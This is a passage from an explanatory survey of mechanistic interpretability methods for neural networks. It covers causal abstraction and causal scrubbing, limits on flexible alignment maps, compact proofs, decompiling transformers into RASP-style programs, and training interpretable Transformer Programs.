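An alignment links the two. It assigns each program variable X a group of neurons, Π_X. The groups may not overlap, and any neurons left over go into a group that the program ignores. For each X there is also a function π_X that translates the values of those neurons into a value of X. Together these functions give a map τ, which translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the program, and a map ω, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program. Write L_i for the network under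 intervention i, and Solve(L_i) for the values that all its neurons then take. The program is a constructive abstraction of the network if

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. In other words, a researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the program, and will end up in the same place.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious program computes whether the first pair matches (Y1), then whether the second pair matches (Y2), then whether Y1 equals Y2. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer carry Y1 and the next four carry Y2.

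Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. If a researcher copies the values of the four Y1 neurons from the source run into the base run, the program predicts that the answer will change to "true", because now neither pair matches, and the network does output "true". With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and over half a million ways to choose a base and two sources, one for Y1 and one for Y2. Geiger and colleagues checked them all, and the network's output always matched the program's.

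Few trained networks will pass perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure only shows how often the two agree on ordinary inputs. Geiger and colleagues let the user decide which interventions to count and how to score a near match, because an explanation may need to be exact for some inputs and only roughly right for others. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees and varies across regions of the input space.

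Trained networks also tend to spread a variable over many neurons that carry other variables too. In a simple example, two neurons hold two yes-or-no values along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each neuron depends on both values. Swapping one neuron would mix up the two variables. A researcher can instead rotate the axes back, swap one coordinate, and undo the rotation. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by adjusting it until swaps in the network have the effects that the program predicts. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shapes task, they could learn nothing about its algorithm by looking at the weights, but this method found a rotation under which the obvious program was an abstraction of the network.

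The alignment is an essential part of the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each of the program's variables is represented. The separate groups of neurons provide that information, which people need if they want to edit a variable or watch it while the model runs.

### Causal scrubbing

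Swapping one variable at a time tests an explanation piece by piece. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a test that gives the whole explanation a single score. The test makes every swap that the explanation implies is harmless in a single run, then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

Suppose a model reads three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D checks whether at least one of these is true, and part C is irrelevant to the task. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the explanation is right, a researcher can run the model on the first input using part A's activation from the second without hurting the model's performance. Part C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output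 to the input, and for each part it picks at random among the inputs that are equivalent under the explanation.

Many earlier researchers tested whether a part mattered by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research argues that this tests something different, because a model may need the part's activations to have their usual size and variation even if they carry no information about the task. Zeroing them puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, so its performance may drop for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Replacing them with activations from another input keeps their usual properties but removes their connection to the right answer.

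Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They had earlier concluded that two of its attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. On their scale, 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance when scored against shuffled labels. The explanation recovered 88% when they also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they instead specified the details of the third head, and 72% when they included both. More specific explanations involve more swaps, up to 51 different inputs in a single run here, so they have more chances to fail. The researchers concluded that their explanation was subtly wrong in several ways.

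Researchers tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Sally" when "Aunt" appears again. The simple version recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer language model. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers expanded the account to let the head compare three consecutive tokens and to include several other routes for information.

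Unlike causal abstraction, causal scrubbing never intervenes on the program itself and only uses it to choose the swaps, as Geiger and colleagues point out. It therefore checks only whether the network's parts and the program's variables sort inputs into the same groups. For example, a program that computed "neither b nor c" where the network computes "b or c" would allow the same swaps. The method also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, or test a swap if no other input in the data has the required property.

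Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later called it by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. He also wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. In his view, nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and researchers should judge their methods by how much they help with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. This is compatible with Shlegeris's claim, since those networks are toys. The important disagreement is whether the success will extend to larger models.

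### Missing parts and idle parts

A program can pass many intervention tests and still be incomplete, meaning that it leaves out part of what the network does. Suppose a network computes the same rule in two places, and either copy is enough to get the answer. A program that describes only the first copy will match the network's outputs. But if someone deletes the first copy, the network will still get the answer, while the program predicts that it will fail. A program can also fail on minimality, by including a component that never makes any difference, alone or together with others.

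*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* credits these criteria to Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of a circuit, a subset of a network's components that carries out one task. In this task, now a standard test case, the model reads a sentence that names two people, such as John and Mary, and stops just before saying who John gave something to. The model should supply "Mary" as the next word. Wang and colleagues treated faithfulness as a score, but to test for completeness and minimality they had to search through possible circuits. The computation this takes grows quickly, because even 20 components have over a million subsets. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests of similar criteria that avoid the search.

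Incomplete explanations can do surprisingly well on causal scrubbing. In the circuit for the "John and Mary" task, some attention heads make the correct name less likely. Redwood Research points out that such heads may be useful in general because they suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply, but on sentences where the rule does apply, they only lower the model's score. An explanation that omits these heads can therefore score higher on those sentences, and the gain can hide the loss from its other omissions. Redwood Research suggests having an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever that changes the score most. An explanation that omits something important should then lose its good score.

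### When several programs pass

More than one program can be a causal abstraction of the same network. For example, a network might first copy a, b and c into a hidden layer, then compute p and q from the copies, and finally output "p or q". Q is clearly an abstraction of this network, and so is P. For P, we can align u with the pair of copies of b and c, and translate the pair as 1 if either copy is 1. If we run the network on the base (1,0,0) and swap in the pair from the source (0,1,0), the copies become 1, 1 and 0, and the network outputs 1, as P predicts. The same holds for every other base and source.

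No part of this network holds a single value for "b or c". P succeeds because its alignment leaves out p and q, where the network's steps differ from P's. P always correctly predicts the effect of swapping the copied pair, but it is wrong about what the network does next.

Some rival programs are harmless because they all accurately describe the same process, in more or less detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly, comparing neighbouring items and swapping those in the wrong order. A description that leaves out the individual comparisons shows how the list looks after each pass. One that also leaves out the passes shows only an unsorted list becoming a sorted one.

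Other rival explanations are harder to reconcile. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list all the candidate explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also align with one network under interventions, and one algorithm could align with different places in the same network. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) take this to mean that an explanation may not be unique whether researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, or find a circuit first and then interpret it.

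Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. One answer is that it only needs to predict the model's behaviour and help people control it, in which case two explanations that do so equally well are equally good. This seems reasonable for interventions that researchers have already tried, but less so when they plan a new one, such as editing the model, and explanations that did equally well before predict different results.

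### Maps that can fit anything

The number of programs that pass also depends on which functions researchers may use to translate between the network and the program. Distributed alignment search uses rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible function is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, as long as the interventions only use values that arise from real inputs.

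The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can, and that the network has enough neurons, arranged in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. The two most important assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. The translation can then behave like an enormous lookup table. It maps the layer's state to the input, and the input to the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, it returns a state that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

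Sutter and colleagues then trained such translations to see whether they could be found in practice. They started with a version of the shapes task that used lists of numbers instead of shapes. With rotations, the match between the network and the obvious program became much worse in the third layer. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern, which seems to show where the network keeps its variables. With a more flexible, non-linear translation, the pattern disappeared and the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible translation scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

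They repeated the experiment on the "John and Mary" task with Pythia, a family of language models. The algorithm determines the order in which the names appear, then uses it to pick a name. Only the two largest of the four models they tested learned the task. But the flexible translation aligned the algorithm with all four, and did so perfectly when their weights were still random. A model that can't do a task isn't running an algorithm for it, so in these cases the alignment must have come from the translation.

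If researchers went back to rotations and other linear translations, they would miss information that networks store in non-linear ways, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information this way. For that reason, Geiger and colleagues did not want to build linearity into the theory. They would instead treat each proposed way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test by experiment. Linear translations can also find variables that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a rotation can do this by making use of a neuron that plays no causal role in the model.

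A better reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable translation exists. Sutter and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the translation from limited data, or that the learned version will work on new inputs. One of the algorithms they tried on the first task, which copies the first list and works out the answer from there, never scored much above 50% with any translation. They think a larger translation network would have succeeded. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also points out that the translations were hard to find, even for researchers who knew they existed. It connects the theorem with an old argument in philosophy that almost any physical system carries out any computation, if we can freely choose how to map its states onto the computation's steps. The theorem shows that requiring the right causes and effects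 isn't enough on its own to block this argument, though philosophers had hoped it would be.

The simplicity of the translation is also informative. When Sutter and colleagues followed the largest Pythia model through training, an eight-layer translation gave nearly perfect results from the start. Translations with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear ones came close only in the fully trained model, and their results followed much the same course as the model's performance. This suggests that researchers should report an intervention test's score along with the complexity of the translation and the score the same kind of translation gets on an untrained network. Researchers who use probes already do something similar when they check how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, but Sutter and colleagues point out that probing research never settled how complex a probe should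 be allowed to be.

### Asking whether two networks share a program

Sun and Toneva avoid some of these problems by testing whether two networks run the same algorithm, without identifying it. They consider two explanations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To apply this definition, they make variants of each network by changing components that have no role in the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. They check whether a network's internal representations are more like those of its own variant than those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, both results should be equally likely. The score is 1 if a network's own variant is closer exactly half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

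They tested the method on known answers, using the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and converted them into transformers. Four of the solutions sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same solution scored high, and pairs with different solutions scored lower. Two different sorting solutions scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting solution and a counting solution scored only 0.01, so the method also detected the broad similarity between sorting methods.

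Sun and Toneva compared Pythia models with models from the GPT-2 family on the "John and Mary" task. Earlier studies had found that models of different sizes in the same family use the same circuit, but that the two families use different circuits. The new scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

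If the method is reliable, a program that explains a small model could also explain a much larger one, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, without researchers having to reverse-engineer the larger model. But to make the variants, researchers must already know which components matter for the task. The method also compares representations by how well a linear function maps one to the other, so it could miss a similarity that only a non-linear function would reveal.

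### Proof

Each of these experiments covers only the inputs and interventions tested, and testing them all is possible only when there are few. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues looked for proofs that would hold for all inputs. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

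The simplest proof is to run the model on every input and count the errors. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. This proof gives the exact accuracy, but people can produce it without understanding the model and won't learn how the model works by reading it.

An explanation can make the proof much shorter. Suppose the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can then use the weights to check that larger numbers always attract enough extra attention, and that the model copies every number clearly enough, without checking every combination of numbers. The explanation won't be exact, so the proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. If the explanation leaves out a lot, the guaranteed accuracy will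 be far below the model's real accuracy.

The length of a proof about a model and the strength of its guarantee can show how good an explanation is. Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model worked, and more faithful explanations led to stronger guarantees. This test doesn't depend on a sample of inputs, and a flexible translation can't make a bad explanation pass, because the proof has to follow from the model's actual weights.

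The main obstacle is the part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, which consists of many small errors with no pattern that a short proof could use. These errors often cancel out in practice, but a short proof can't show that they do, so it has to assume the worst case at each step, and these assumptions add up. A longer proof can account for the errors in more detail and recover some of the lost accuracy, but it requires more computation. Larger models have more steps at which the errors can build up.

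## Translating a trained transformer's weights into a program

Researchers can derive a surrogate program from a model's weights as well as from its outputs. If they translate each part of the network into code, the program should match the network's outputs from the start. They then have to make the program readable, which can be harder than the translation.

### Rules for hidden units

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) extracts a logic program, a set of rules that each state when some fact holds, from an ordinary layered network. It records the value of every unit on the training data and works backwards from the output. The rule-learning algorithm C5.0 first finds thresholds in the last hidden layer that separate the answers. For each of those thresholds, it then finds thresholds in the previous layer that predict which side a unit will fall on, and it repeats this layer by layer back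 to the inputs.

Their small example is a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has hidden layers of four and two units. In plain words, the program is:

```
answer 0 if unit 0 of layer 2 is at most -0.372
answer 1 otherwise
unit 0 of layer 2 is at most -0.372 if unit 1 of layer 1 is at most 0.223
unit 0 of layer 2 is at most -0.372 if unit 1 of layer 1 is above 0.746
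unit 1 of layer 1 is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0
unit 1 of layer 1 is above 0.746 if both inputs are 1
```

The program is right for all four inputs. The network computes unit 0 of layer 2 from all four units in layer 1, but the program uses only one of them, because one is enough to predict unit 0 on these inputs. C5.0 fits its rules to recorded values, so the translation is exact only in the ideal case. On a larger version of the task, with ten inputs, two of which matter, the networks were 95.1% to 96.3% accurate and the programs 92.6% to 94%. When three inputs mattered, the networks stayed above 90%, but the programs fell to between 80.7% and 83.4%.

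Even an exact program of this kind would be hard to read. It grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son accept that people may struggle to inspect it by eye. A rule about unit 57 also means little to someone who doesn't know what that unit stands for. The program can still be useful for automatic analysis. Trieu and Son counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules and found that only a few of the 128 units in one network mattered much. A new network they trained with ten hidden units was just as accurate.

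### A language shaped like a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text, and each of its layers updates these lists in two steps. Attention heads first move information between positions. A small feed-forward network then processes each position's list separately.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language designed to mirror these steps. Variables in a RASP program are either sequences as long as the input or tables that mark pairs of positions. An elementwise operation works on each position of a sequence separately, as a feed-forward layer does. For example, the letters in "hi" have positions [0, 1], and adding 1 to each position gives [1, 2].

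Two other operations together imitate an attention head. "Select" compares every pair of positions and makes a table of which pairs meet a condition. For each position, "aggregate" then averages the values at the positions selected for it. If each position selects itself and everything before it, aggregating [10, 20, 30] gives [10, 15, 20]. If each position selects only the position equally far from the other end, aggregating the letters of "hey" gives "yeh".

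RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. So a RASP program shows how many layers and heads would be enough to run it. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, which gives researchers networks whose algorithms they already know.

Compiling a program shows that a transformer can run it, but not that ordinary training would find it. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to reproduce the attention patterns of one of their programs as well as the right answers. The trained model was 99.9% accurate, and its attention closely followed the program's.

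Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, go in the opposite direction from Tracr. They start with transformers trained in the standard way and recover programs in a dialect they call D-RASP. One of their models had learned to read a string of letters and output the most frequent one. Slightly simplified, its program is:

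```
1. a1 = aggregate(token)
2. scores = project(a1)
3. prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The variable "token" represents each character as a column of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. Suppose the input is a start marker, the letters o, b, r, o, and a separator. Line 1 has no "select", so it averages over everything so far. At the separator, the result is 2/6 for o and 1/6 each for b, r and the two markers. Line 2 multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 and leaves out the markers. Line 3 turns the scores into probabilities, and o gets nearly all of the probability. If line 2 included the markers, the letter in a one-letter string would tie with both of them at 1/3.

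### An exact translation

D-RASP stays closer to a real transformer than RASP does. Its "select" gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and its "aggregate" takes an average weighted by those scores. If q describes the current position i and k describes an earlier position s, the score is

α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

where A is a table of numbers. When q and k are columns with a single 1, the formula just looks up one entry in the table, such as the row for "o" and the column for "b". The rows and columns therefore stand for characters or positions, which people can read, whereas the numbers inside a transformer have no such labels.

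In the first layer, the transformer represents each position as the sum of a vector for its token and a vector for the position itself. An attention score is a product of two such sums, so it expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a "select" line, with a table that comes directly from the weights. Two "aggregate" lines then use the total score, one to collect tokens and the other to collect positions. The feed-forward layer becomes an elementwise operation. The next layer works the same way but starts with more variables. At the end, a "project" line for each variable gives its contribution to the output.

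Layer normalisation keeps the contributions from separating neatly. At each position, it subtracts the average of the numbers there and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on all the numbers at once. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing this divisor with a constant has a negligible effect on the model's outputs. They cite earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned trained language models to satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance.

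Given the assumption, they prove that every transformer built like GPT-2 has a D-RASP program with the same outputs. They also prove that a linear function of the program's variables gives the transformer's internal values at every layer. So the unsimplified program corresponds to the model's steps as well as its answers.

### Why the program is so long

Every attention head makes a new version of every existing variable, so a layer with four heads multiplies the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues also try to split each feed-forward layer into separate operations on single variables, which doubles the number. Starting from two variables, a model with four heads per layer therefore has 20 after one layer, 200 after two, 2,000 after three and 20,000 after four.

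The one-layer model for the most frequent letter translates into 56 lines. Sixteen are "select" lines, eight are "aggregate" lines, ten are elementwise operations and 20 are projections. The other two add a constant and make the prediction. The four-layer model for the same task translates into 16,201,616 lines. Most of them are "select" lines, because each head needs one for every pair of variables. The last layer alone has 16 million, because it has four heads and 2,000 variables.

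The program's length depends on the number of layers and heads but not on how many numbers the model stores per position. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually wrote a formula for each of those numbers, so wider models had longer translations. The individual formulas also meant little to a reader. The one-layer model for letters stores 256 numbers per position, and a similar model for strings of 0s and 1s stores 16, but their D-RASP programs are essentially the same.

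### Cutting it down

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by putting a gate on each connection between the model's components. When a gate closes, a constant replaces the value that would have passed through, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. Training adjusts the gates and constants together, penalising both open gates and outputs that differ from the original model's. A heavier penalty on open gates gives a shorter program that matches the model less well.

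Writing out 16 million lines before pruning would be impractical, so they first prune whole connections between components, then paths through several components, and finally individual "select" terms. They also learn the constants that replace the divisors in layer normalisation.

Redwood Research warned that setting activations to zero can cause damage, and the learned constants avoid some of it. But because the constants are trained to preserve the outputs, they may also make up for some of what the cuts remove.

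Next, the researchers try to replace the remaining parts with simple operations from a library they wrote. One library table picks out matching tokens, and another picks out the previous position. One elementwise function sets the largest number to 1 and the rest to 0. When nothing in the library fits, they simplify the numbers in a table or show what an elementwise operation does to sample inputs. The library replaced 34% of the "select" operations in the published programs, 30% of the projections and 19% of the elementwise operations. Readers have to interpret most of the rest from heat maps.

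A decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs, and Huang and colleagues then choose the shortest program that does. This is a strict measure of fidelity, because the program matches on an input only if it makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counts towards the model's training. If an answer has 100 tokens and errors are independent, the program needs to match about 99.9% of the tokens to match 90% of the answers. The score compares only outputs, so the argument that a short program reflects the model's own steps rests mainly on how the researchers derived it from the weights.

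### Which models they could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. They trained some models on algorithmic tasks such as sorting and copying, and others to predict which characters could come next in a string from a formal language (a set of strings defined by a rule). They counted a model as generalising to longer inputs if it got at least 90% of the longest strings right.

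| Tasks | Decompiled, among models that generalised | Decompiled, among models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and copying strings with repeated symbols. The programs for both models that find the most frequent letter shrank to three lines, one from 56 and the other from 16,201,616.

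Some of the published programs have match scores below 90%, despite the 90% rule, because the last step, which uses the library, can lower the score. One program for finding the majority in three interleaved strings fell from 92% to 80%, and one for counting upwards fell from 94% to 86%. For both tasks, a program from a model with a different architecture stayed above 90%.

Earlier work gave Huang and colleagues a reason to compare decompilation with performance on longer inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines a restricted form of RASP and presents the conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short program in that language solves the task. Later work linked this idea to C-RASP, a dialect that works by counting. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP. None of this showed whether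 trained models contain such programs. Their decompilation results are the most direct evidence so far that many do.

### Copying a string

One of the models had learned to copy a string in which no number appears twice. In simplified form, its program is:

```
1. s1 = select(the position just before this one)
2. a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
3. s2 = select(positions where a1 equals this token)
4. a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
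5. scores1 = project(a2)
6. scores2 = a fixed preference for the end marker
7. prediction = softmax(scores1 + scores2)
```

Suppose the string is 14, 23, 6, 9, followed by a separator. Lines 1 and 2 label each position with the token before it, so the position holding 23 gets the label 14, the position holding 6 gets the label 23, and so on. At the separator, a special rule in line 3 makes the program output the first number, 14. To find the number after 14, the program selects the position labelled 14 (line 3), fetches the 23 stored there (line 4), and turns it into the next output (line 5). After the final 9 there is no next number to fetch, so the preference in line 6 makes the program stop.

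This is the induction head that researchers had already found in language models, and the method recovered it automatically. The numbers must be unique because, if 14 appeared twice, line 3 would select the positions after both copies, and line 4 would mix two different numbers.

Another model learned to copy strings in which single numbers could repeat but pairs of neighbouring numbers could not. At step 3,300 of training, it matched the current number and the previous number separately and added the two scores, so the position where both matched scored highest. By the end of training, a feed-forward layer was combining three neighbouring numbers into one variable, with a slot for every possible combination. The model's accuracy on the longest strings had barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.7%.

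The sorting program has five lines. As Bakalova (2026) explains, the most important is the first, which favours the smallest numbers larger than the current one. An elementwise operation then turns the resulting mixture into a definite choice. For example, if the model has just output 9 and the remaining numbers are 10 and 15, the program picks 10.

### Matching brackets

The formal languages include strings of opening and closing brackets, written "a" and "b", with a limit on how deeply the brackets may nest. The program for a limit of four levels is:

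```
1. a1 = aggregate(token)
2. new_a1 = elementwise(a1)
3. scores = project(new_a1)
4. prediction = sigmoid(scores)
```

Line 1 averages over everything so far, as in the program for the most frequent letter. This gives the shares of opening brackets ("a"), closing brackets ("b") and the start marker, but the rules of the language depend on counts. Line 2 can still apply these rules because the start marker always appears once, so its share represents a count of one. It allows another "a" if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of the start marker. It allows a "b" if there are more "a"s than "b"s, and it allows the string to end if the two are equal. Line 3 passes these scores on unchanged, and line 4 evaluates each character separately, so it can allow more than one.

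| String so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of start marker | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | a, end |
| a a b | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | a, b |
| a a a a | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | b |
| a a b b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | a, end |

Nothing in the library matched line 2, so Huang and colleagues worked out its three rules by looking at what it did to sample inputs. A person therefore supplied the most informative part of this explanation. The program matched the model on about 99% of test strings. The rules above would let the invalid string "b a" end, because it has equal numbers of both brackets, even though its first bracket closes nothing. Since the test strings were all valid, the test doesn't show whether the model would make the same mistake.

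The programs extracted from the models for limits of two and twelve levels are longer variants of this one, with nine and fourteen lines. The two-level model gives opening and closing brackets different weights, and other lines in its program correct for that. The length of an extracted program therefore depends partly on how the model happened to learn its task.

### How stable the programs are

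Pruning the same model again might produce a different program. Huang and colleagues compared all their pruning runs that matched the model more than 90% of the time. For 10 of 21 models, every run gave the published program. For 17 of 21, every run kept either a subset or a superset of the published program's connections.

They also trained ten copies of a model for each algorithmic task, each from different random weights. The ten models trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all gave the same program. This is possible because a D-RASP program doesn't specify which layer or head performs each operation. The method decompiled nine of the ten models trained to copy a string backwards and found four different programs. Such differences are unsurprising, since Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs for a single task.

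### What a failed decompilation shows

Huang and colleagues argue that their method's failures are also informative. Earlier theory suggests that models which can't handle longer inputs rely on rules of thumb that no short program captures. If so, there is no short program to extract, which they call "an interesting scientific insight" about transformers. They also checked whether their assumption about layer normalisation caused the failures. When they pruned the failed models again with normalisation left intact, most still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match.

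But five of the failures were models that had generalised, with perfect scores at every length tested. In all five, the researchers could not replace the divisors with constants and still match the model. One of the five fits their argument, because theory predicts that C-RASP can't express its language, which contains strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. They suspect that this model did well only because the test strings weren't hard enough.

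At least two of the others clearly have short programs. For the language of brackets nested up to three levels deep, changing "four times" to "three times" in the rule for opening brackets gives a four-line program. Another language contains strings of "a"s whose length is a multiple of four. For even lengths, the method had extracted a five-line program that compares the current position with the position of the start marker, and the same comparison could check for multiples of four. The models may not work this way, but if they do, and layer normalisation carries out part of the computation, the method would miss it.

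Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program if the divisors matter, or if a feed-forward layer cannot be split into separate operations. They consider this uncommon. It did not happen in any of the eight algorithmic tasks, but the divisors mattered in five of the 14 formal languages where the models generalised.

The link between generalising and being decompilable also had at least six exceptions among the 80 models trained from different random weights. Two of the ten models for interleaved strings could be decompiled, although none generalised. All ten models for copying strings with unique pairs generalised, but only seven could be decompiled. For copying backwards, nine could be decompiled but only eight generalised.

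Whether a short program can match a model can also depend on the inputs. Huang and colleagues took six models that they had failed to decompile. All six were almost perfect on strings of up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest strings. When the program had to match the model only on the shorter strings, three of the six could be decompiled, so the earlier failures showed only that no short program matched those three at every length up to 150 tokens. The other three still could not be decompiled, which fits the view that some models work in a complicated way even on inputs they handle well.

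### Small models and single tasks

These models are all small, with at most four layers, four heads per layer and 256 numbers per position. Each learned one artificial task. They also use absolute positions, meaning that each model learns a separate vector for every position. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory about longer inputs is best developed for it, but current language models more often represent position in other ways. Instead of decompiling ordinary transformers, some researchers constrain a transformer during training so that it is easier to translate.

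Huang and colleagues doubt that a short RASP program could describe a whole language model, which has to learn grammar, facts about the world and much else from varied text. But they think a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks. The induction heads that researchers have found in language models are one reason to expect this.

If so, a program would have an advantage over a circuit, which usually applies only to sentences of a fixed form and length because it records connections between particular positions. In the copying task, the number to output next could be anywhere in the string, so the circuit would have to connect every position to the prediction. The program covers all of them with one "select" line. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their method can extract such programs from a language model.

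## Training networks so that an exact program can be read off

Huang and colleagues used transformers trained in the ordinary way, and their method failed when it could not separate part of a network into readable steps. Other researchers restrict the network before training so that any weights it learns correspond to a program. Translating the network into a program then always works, but training has to find a good solution within the restrictions.

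### Named variables and lookup tables

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced this approach for transformers. The components of an ordinary transformer all add their outputs to the same list of numbers, where the outputs overlap. In a Transformer Program, each component writes to its own slot, and each slot holds one named variable, such as the token at that position. Each component reads only a few of these variables, and training selects which ones.

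Friedman and colleagues also limit what each component can do. One kind of attention head has a table that pairs every value of one variable with a single value of another. Each position copies from the closest matching position, or from the start marker if none matches. A second kind of head adds up a number from all the matching positions, which lets it count. A feed-forward layer reads two variables and acts as a lookup table, so if each variable has eight possible values, the table has 64 rows. Every variable then contributes to the score of each possible answer, and the program outputs the answer with the highest total.

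One network learned a task in which letters and numbers alternate and the last letter may have appeared before. The right output is the number that followed it then, so the answer for "a1b2b2a" is 1. In plain words, the program is:

```
1. previous = the token just before this one
2. answer   = the token at the closest position
              where previous equals the current letter
```

At the final "a", line 2 finds the 1, because the token before the 1 was "a". This is the induction head again. The program got every test example right. The actual Python is longer because a table cannot express "just before this one" as a general rule, so the code lists each case: position 3 reads position 2, position 4 reads position 3, and so on.

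On seven standard tasks, such as sorting and matching brackets, the best programs were 160 to 892 lines long after automatic trimming. They also tended to be more complex than necessary. A person can write a program that reverses a string using two layers of one head each, but the best learned program used three layers of eight heads each. A sorting program relied partly on rules of thumb. For example, one head attended to a 1 when filling the first positions in the output and to a 4 when filling later ones.

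### What training loses

Training adjusts weights a little at a time, so it can't switch abruptly from one variable to another. Instead, each component starts with a weighted mixture of its options, and lowering a setting called the temperature gradually turns the mixture into a single choice. Suppose two options have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 3, their weights are 58% and 42%. At 1, they are 73% and 27%, and at 0.1 the first option has more than 99.99%. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01, then keep only the top option for each choice. The Python program matches this final network exactly.

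The extracted program may not match the network that was doing well earlier in training. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained networks of this kind to add one- or two-digit numbers. Partway through one run, the network with mixtures got 90.50% of answers completely right, but the program extracted from it at that moment got only 14.16%. Continuing the run until the choices had sharpened brought accuracy to 56.12%, so some of the loss was permanent.

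Training sometimes fails to find a good program even when the restrictions allow one. Friedman and colleagues knew that a good program for reversing strings existed, but with 16 symbols and strings of up to 16 tokens, training found programs that got only about 24% of tokens right. When they set the attention tables and the choice of variables by hand and trained the rest, three runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%.

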